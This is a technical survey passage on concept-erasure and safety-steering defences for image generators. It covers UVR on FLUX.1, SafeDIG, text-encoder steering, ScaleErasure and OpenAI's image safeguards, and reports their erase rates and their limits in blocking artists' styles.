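In *Unified Safe In-context Image Generation in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much attention flows between the groups at each of 28 denoising steps, averaging over ten prompts. When FLUX.1 generated an image from text, the prompt dominated attention in the single-stream blocks for about the first three steps. After that, the output image attended mainly to itself. When FLUX.1 Kontext edited a picture, attention from the output to the reference dominated until the last few steps, when the output's attention to itself took over.

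This matters for the causal period, the run of steps in which CRE edits. A window of three steps might be enough to block a style named in the prompt, but with a reference picture the style could come back as soon as the edits stop. High attention doesn't prove influence, because the later steps might only be copying details of something already settled. An operator should still start by editing every step on such a model and shorten the window only if tests show that the shorter one still blocks the copying.

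One of the researchers' own experiments suggests that even text prompts may need more than the first few steps. Their defence adds noise to the affected patches, normally only at the start. They also tried adding it at every step. The table shows the percentage of images that still contained the concept:

| Concept | No defence | Noise in early steps | Noise at every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 43.2 | 9.3 | 0.8 |
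| Pikachu | 100 | 27.9 | 19.2 |
| Blood | 68 | 33.3 | 8.3 |
| Weapons | 72 | 40 | 35.5 |

Similarity between the images and ordinary captions barely changed, except in the weapons test, where it fell from 30.9 to 30.0. Some of the extra removal may be damage to the image, since noise in the last steps can make an object unrecognisable to a classifier.

### How UVR finds and suppresses a concept

The defence is called the Unified Visual Safety Regulator (UVR). Like CRE, it works from examples and doesn't change the model's weights. It looks for signs of the concept in the developing output rather than in the user's prompt or reference picture, so the same procedure works whether the concept came from words or from a picture.

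To prepare UVR for a concept, the operator generates a few images that contain it, and a segmentation tool marks where it appears. UVR stores the attention output for the marked patches at the final denoising step. These stored vectors are called anchors, and two images gave 29 of them. During generation, UVR compares each patch's attention output $O_t(h,w)$ with the $N$ anchors $o_n$ and flags the patch if

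$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\frac{O_t(h,w)\cdot o_n}{\sqrt D}\ \ge\ \tau$$

where $D$ is the length of the vectors and $\tau$ a threshold. Yang and colleagues make this comparison in the tenth single-stream block.

The average of these dot products equals the dot product with the average anchor. UVR would therefore flag the same patches if it stored one averaged vector in place of all 29. This may be why extra examples made little difference. With anchors from one image, 9.4 per cent of images remained unsafe, compared with 8.9 per cent with anchors from eight. For an illustrator who works in both ink and watercolour, a single average might match neither technique well. Scoring each patch by its highest dot product with any anchor would probably work better.

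The flagged patches tend to be scattered, so UVR keeps only the connected regions with the highest scores and, in editing, adds a margin around them. To limit the influence of text and reference tokens on these patches, it multiplies the patches' attention scores for those tokens, before the softmax, by 0.2 in the core of the region and 0.4 in the margin. It also multiplies their scores for unflagged output patches by 1.05. In text-to-image generation, it also replaces 99.9 per cent of the core patches' attention output with random noise during the early steps, and the model later fills the gap from the surrounding image.

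Suppose a flagged patch attends to only two tokens, with a score of 4 for a reference token and 2 for a harmless output patch. The reference token gets 88 per cent of the attention. UVR multiplies the scores by 0.2 and 1.05, giving 0.8 and 2.1, which cuts that share to 21 per cent. But attention scores can be negative, and then the multiplication has the opposite effect. Scores of −4 and −2 become −0.8 and −2.1, and the reference token's share rises from 12 to 79 per cent. The published results suggest that this isn't a serious problem in practice, but subtracting a fixed amount from the reference token's score would avoid it.

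### UVR's erase rates

Yang and colleagues report erase rates for nudity of 91 per cent in generation and 77 per cent in editing. The first figure matches a test in which 97 of 1,039 prompts written to get past safety filters still produced an unsafe image. The second seems to come from a test in which 46 of 207 unsafe reference pictures still led to an unsafe edit.

The two rates aren't comparable. Most of the 1,039 prompts produced nothing unsafe even without a defence, so the unprotected model would have had an "erase rate" of 57 per cent. It is more informative to compare the number of unsafe images with and without UVR:

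| Task | Source of the test | Unsafe without a defence | Unsafe with UVR | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generation | 854 sexual prompts from I2P | 207 | 40 | 81% |
| Generation | 1,039 adversarial prompts | 449 | 97 | 78% |
| Editing | 207 unsafe pictures from the I2P prompts | 175 | 46 | 74% |
| Editing | 449 unsafe pictures from the adversarial prompts | 402 | 151 | 62% |

By this measure, UVR was somewhat weaker in editing, especially on the last test, where it failed to block about a third of the unsafe reference pictures. It still did far better than the alternatives. Safe Latent Diffusion, the next best defence on that test, left more than 300 unsafe images.

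UVR hardly changed how well images matched the text on harmless requests. For 1,000 ordinary captions, the CLIP score went from 31.31 without UVR to 31.32 with it, and a second measure of the match between image and text went from 87.48 to 87.44. For 100 harmless edits, the second measure went from 85.14 to 85.15. When the reference picture was unsafe, it rose from 81.79 to 88.42, so the edited images followed the instruction better with UVR. Neither score measures how much of the reference picture's harmless content survived, which someone blocking a style would care about.

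UVR increased the time to generate an image from 19 seconds to 25 when it detected something to suppress and to 21 when it didn't. Safe Latent Diffusion took 31 seconds. The anchors also worked on FLUX.1-schnell, a faster version of the same generator, reducing the share of unsafe images from 42.9 to 14.7 per cent. An operator may therefore not need to prepare every concept again after a minor update. But FLUX.1-schnell was trained to imitate the model that supplied the anchors, so the result doesn't extend to an unrelated generator.

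### A style has no edges

UVR's main tests cover nudity, blood, weapons and Pikachu, all of which occupy part of an image. In an appendix, Yang and colleagues also tested Van Gogh's style. Compared with FLUX.1's text-to-image model, UVR reduced the share of images in which they detected the style from 68.5 to 25.6 per cent. This 63 per cent reduction is smaller than the one for nudity in image generation. They give no separate figure for a Van Gogh supplied as a reference picture.

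UVR detects the Van Gogh style at the first denoising step, where the highest patch score was 0.49 for Van Gogh images and 0.22 for ordinary photographs. A threshold of 0.35 therefore separates them. But this score comes from only one patch, so it doesn't show how much of the style UVR detected.

When blocking a style, UVR faces the same problem as IRECE, the add-on that replaces affected regions with noise. If UVR flagged every patch that carries the style, it would also damage the subject. If it flagged only the most typical patches, such as a swirling sky, the rest of the picture would keep the style. UVR would also treat those remaining patches as harmless and slightly strengthen their influence on the flagged ones, so the style could spread back into the flagged patches.

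Editing adds another difficulty, because UVR weakens a flagged patch's attention to all reference tokens. If a user asks for "image 1 in the style of image 2", the output would also lose access to the subject in image 1. An operator could block attention only to image 2, because each group of tokens occupies its own part of the attention matrix. *PromptPack* (2026), a tool for controlling image editors, already masks the connections between text and image separately from the rest. But blocking image 2 completely is equivalent to deleting it from the request, which would serve the artist who permits the hat but not the style no better than a refusal. To keep the hat without the style, the operator would still need something like CRE's projection.

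Single patches may also not contain enough information to identify brushwork. *MotifFlow* (2026), a paper on style transfer, injected features from a style picture into FLUX without their positions. The output took on the palette and some of the texture but little of the distinctive brushwork, and concentrating the attention on fewer patches mostly increased colour contrast. Removing positions also reduced attention between neighbouring patches. If brushwork in FLUX depends on how neighbouring patches relate, a detector that compares patches one at a time may respond mainly to colour.

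For a style, it therefore seems better to use a discriminator on the uploaded picture, as CRE does, and apply an edit to the whole image. Locating content patch by patch works better for the characters and objects on an operator's list.

### Where to edit a transformer

FLUX.1 has 57 blocks, and an operator who adapts CRE has to choose among them. Xue, Wang and colleagues compared three positions in *Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers* (2026). Their method, SafeDIG, takes pairs of safe and harmful prompts that differ as little as possible and trains a sparse autoencoder on the difference in activations within each pair. To cover a new kind of harm, it retrains only the decoder on a few examples. During generation, it either pulls activations towards the safe reconstruction or pushes them away from harmful features.

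SafeDIG ranks the possible positions before training anything. A position scores well if the differences recorded there match the name of the harm and the image tokens, and if the resulting edit is stable across prompts and steps. The researchers also trained a version at each position to see which worked best. They adapted each one to sexual content and measured the percentage of unsafe images in that category and in all seven categories together:

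| Position in FLUX.1 | Sexual content | All categories | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text encoder | 12.9 | 20.5 | 1.4 |
| Double-stream blocks | 11.8 | 18.9 | 6.4 |
| Single-stream blocks | 14.7 | 24.4 | 11.9 |

Without a defence, the figures were 16.5 and 24.7 per cent, so steering the single-stream blocks achieved almost nothing overall. It also disturbed the images most. Steering the double-stream blocks was safest, but only slightly safer than steering the text encoder, and it reduced image quality more. The complete method did considerably better than any of these versions, reducing the overall rate to 11.5 per cent on FLUX.1 and from 45.7 to 25.7 per cent on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large.

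*Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) suggests a similar position, since the last double-stream block had the most influence on the attributes it studied in FLUX.1. However, all of these experiments used text prompts. Yang and colleagues found that attention from the output to the reference picture is strongest in the later single-stream blocks. The best position for a text prompt may therefore work poorly for an uploaded painting, because an edit in the double-stream blocks could miss a style that enters afterwards. Xue and colleagues tested neither reference pictures nor artists' styles.

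*Responsible Text-to-Image Diffusion*, from ICML 2026, keeps the generator frozen and learns concept vectors that it adds to individual attention heads. The method worked on FLUX, PixArt, SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3.5, and the paper reports that attention heads in transformers represent concepts in a nearly linear way. This is encouraging for CRE, whose projection assumes that a concept corresponds to a direction. However, the paper deals with fairness and the removal of unsafe content, so it doesn't show whether a painter's style is equally linear.

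*Steering Fields* (2026) replaces the fixed vector with one that depends on the current state of the image and the denoising step, as CRE's steering vector already does. This makes it one of the newer methods that more closely resemble CRE. It applies the idea to FLUX.1 and Stable Diffusion 3.5 and extends it to editing existing pictures.

### Steering the text encoder

Some methods leave the transformer alone and change only the encoded text it receives. In *Do Models Share Safety Representations?*, Poppi, Cappelletti and colleagues (2026) computed a safety direction in a language model by averaging the difference in activations between 1,000 safe prompts and their unsafe counterparts. To use this direction in an image generator, they ran 27,000 harmless texts through both the language model and the generator's text encoder, and fitted a mapping from the first model's representations to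 the second's. They then converted the safety direction with this mapping and added it to the text encoder's output. The procedure needs no unsafe examples on the generator's side.

On FLUX.1-schnell, the best mapping from Llama 3.1 reduced the share of unsafe images from 30.7 to 3.8 per cent, while FID rose from 29.2 to 34.4. On Z-Image-Turbo, it reduced the share from 30.4 to 0.2 per cent, but FID rose from 31.7 to 73.5, a severe loss of quality. A random direction also lowered the share on Z-Image-Turbo, to 17.1 per cent, so some of the reduction there probably comes from disrupting the prompt. On the two FLUX models, a random direction had almost no effect.

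This approach is of little use against copying from a picture. In FLUX.1 Kontext, the reference picture enters as image tokens and never passes through the text encoder. Qwen-Image, another generator in the experiment, encodes its prompts with a vision-language model, so steering could in principle affect reference pictures too, but Poppi and colleagues tested it only on text.

Weight edits for FLUX have the same limitation. *BEM* (2026) describes one that erases the Studio Ghibli style. In eight of ten sample prompts, the edit changed the style and an earlier method did not. The paper gives no scores for erasing this style, and all the prompts were text.

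### Generators that work from coarse to fine

Some current generators create images without removing noise. Infinity, a next-scale autoregressive model, starts with a grid of one token and predicts a series of larger grids, each based on the ones before it. *ScaleErasure* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) adapts concept erasure to this design.

At each scale, the model outputs scores called logits, which determine the value of each token. ScaleErasure runs the model on two extra prompts, one for the unwanted concept and one for a safe replacement. Where it decides to intervene, it replaces the normal guidance with

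$$\ell=\ell_{\text{none}}+\beta\,(\ell_{\text{safe}}-\ell_{\text{unsafe}})$$

where $\ell_{\text{none}}$ are the logits without a prompt and $\beta$ is the guidance scale. It intervenes only at scales 3 to 8. The first two scales fix the overall structure of the image, and the last few mostly add detail. Within those scales, it changes only the tokens that match the unwanted concept, and only some of the binary values that make up each token. Stopping after scale 8 keeps the extra time to 9 per cent.

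On sexual prompts, ScaleErasure reduced the number of exposed body parts found by a detector from 1,042 to 182. It also erased Pikachu and SpongeBob, with a better average balance between removal and preservation than the other methods in the comparison. Wang and colleagues didn't test artists' styles, but one of their results suggests that erasing a style could damage the image. When they let the method change every token, the share of images with nudity fell from 10.0 to 3.7 per cent, but FID rose from 2.9 to 73.1. Changing only a small set of tokens protects the image, but a style isn't confined to a small set. The fine texture of a style may also appear at the later scales, which ScaleErasure doesn't change.

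Infinity still receives its prompt through cross-attention layers, so CRE's projection would be easier to apply to it than to FLUX. The operator would have to find a range of scales instead of a range of denoising steps.

### When a text edit does not reach the image

Unified multimodal models answer questions and generate images with largely the same network. In *Do Text Edits Generalize to Visual Generation?*, Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether editing a fact through text also changes the images, which would be convenient for operators. They made 2,971 edits to three models. One edit, for instance, changed the colour of apples to blue. The researchers then asked for a picture of an apple without mentioning the colour, and a vision-language model checked the result.

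The edits changed the models' text answers in up to 92 per cent of cases for some kinds of fact. In the best overall result for images, only 18.5 per cent of the pictures reflected the edit, although the same model gave the edited answer in text 76 per cent of the time. Every model improved to some degree when asked to reason in words before drawing the picture. Ovis-U1 improved the most, from 9.7 to 28.3 per cent.

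Gao and colleagues trace the gap to the connection between the language model and the image generator. A small change in activations can alter the next word but be too weak to alter a picture, or it can be lost before it reaches the generator. In Ovis-U1, a fixed projection between the two parts seems to filter out much of the edit. Written reasoning avoids this problem because it reaches the generator as ordinary text.

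Edits to facts about who created something were among the hardest to see in the images, partly because authorship is rarely visible in a picture. The result therefore doesn't directly measure how hard a style is to edit, and the experiment changed facts rather than removing abilities. It is still a reason not to test a block through conversation. A model may generate text that denies knowledge of an illustrator, or that rules out imitating her, and still copy her style in its images, particularly when the user uploads one of her drawings.

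### What image services disclose

The designs described so far belong to models with published weights. Much less is public about the largest commercial services. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) describes an image generator embedded in GPT-4o, then the company's general model, that could transform input images. OpenAI has replaced that generator several times since, and it is unclear how much of the design remains.

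OpenAI's recent models are more useful for copying from pictures, whether or not the user has permission. *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (September 2026) advertises better preservation of the subjects in users' reference photos. *Introducing Images 2.6* (November 2026) promises that characters and products will stay consistent through repeated edits, and reports that people create 4 billion images a week. If each of those involved one uploaded picture, even a detector with a 0.1 per cent false-alarm rate would wrongly flag 4 million pictures a week.

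OpenAI's April 2026 system card for ChatGPT Images 2.0 lists classifiers that check the text of a request and any uploaded pictures, and a final check of the generated image. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) describes the later safeguards as based on the same foundations, with additions for new risks. Each listed safeguard allows or blocks a request or an image, and none edits the model's internal representations. OpenAI and its competitors may use representation editing without saying so, and an outsider can't tell from a finished image whether the activations behind it were edited.

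A service with this arrangement could run CRE's discriminator as part of its existing check on uploaded pictures. But only the company that runs the model can add CRE's edit. A business that buys images through another company's API can't access the activations, so it can only check pictures before sending them and after receiving them.
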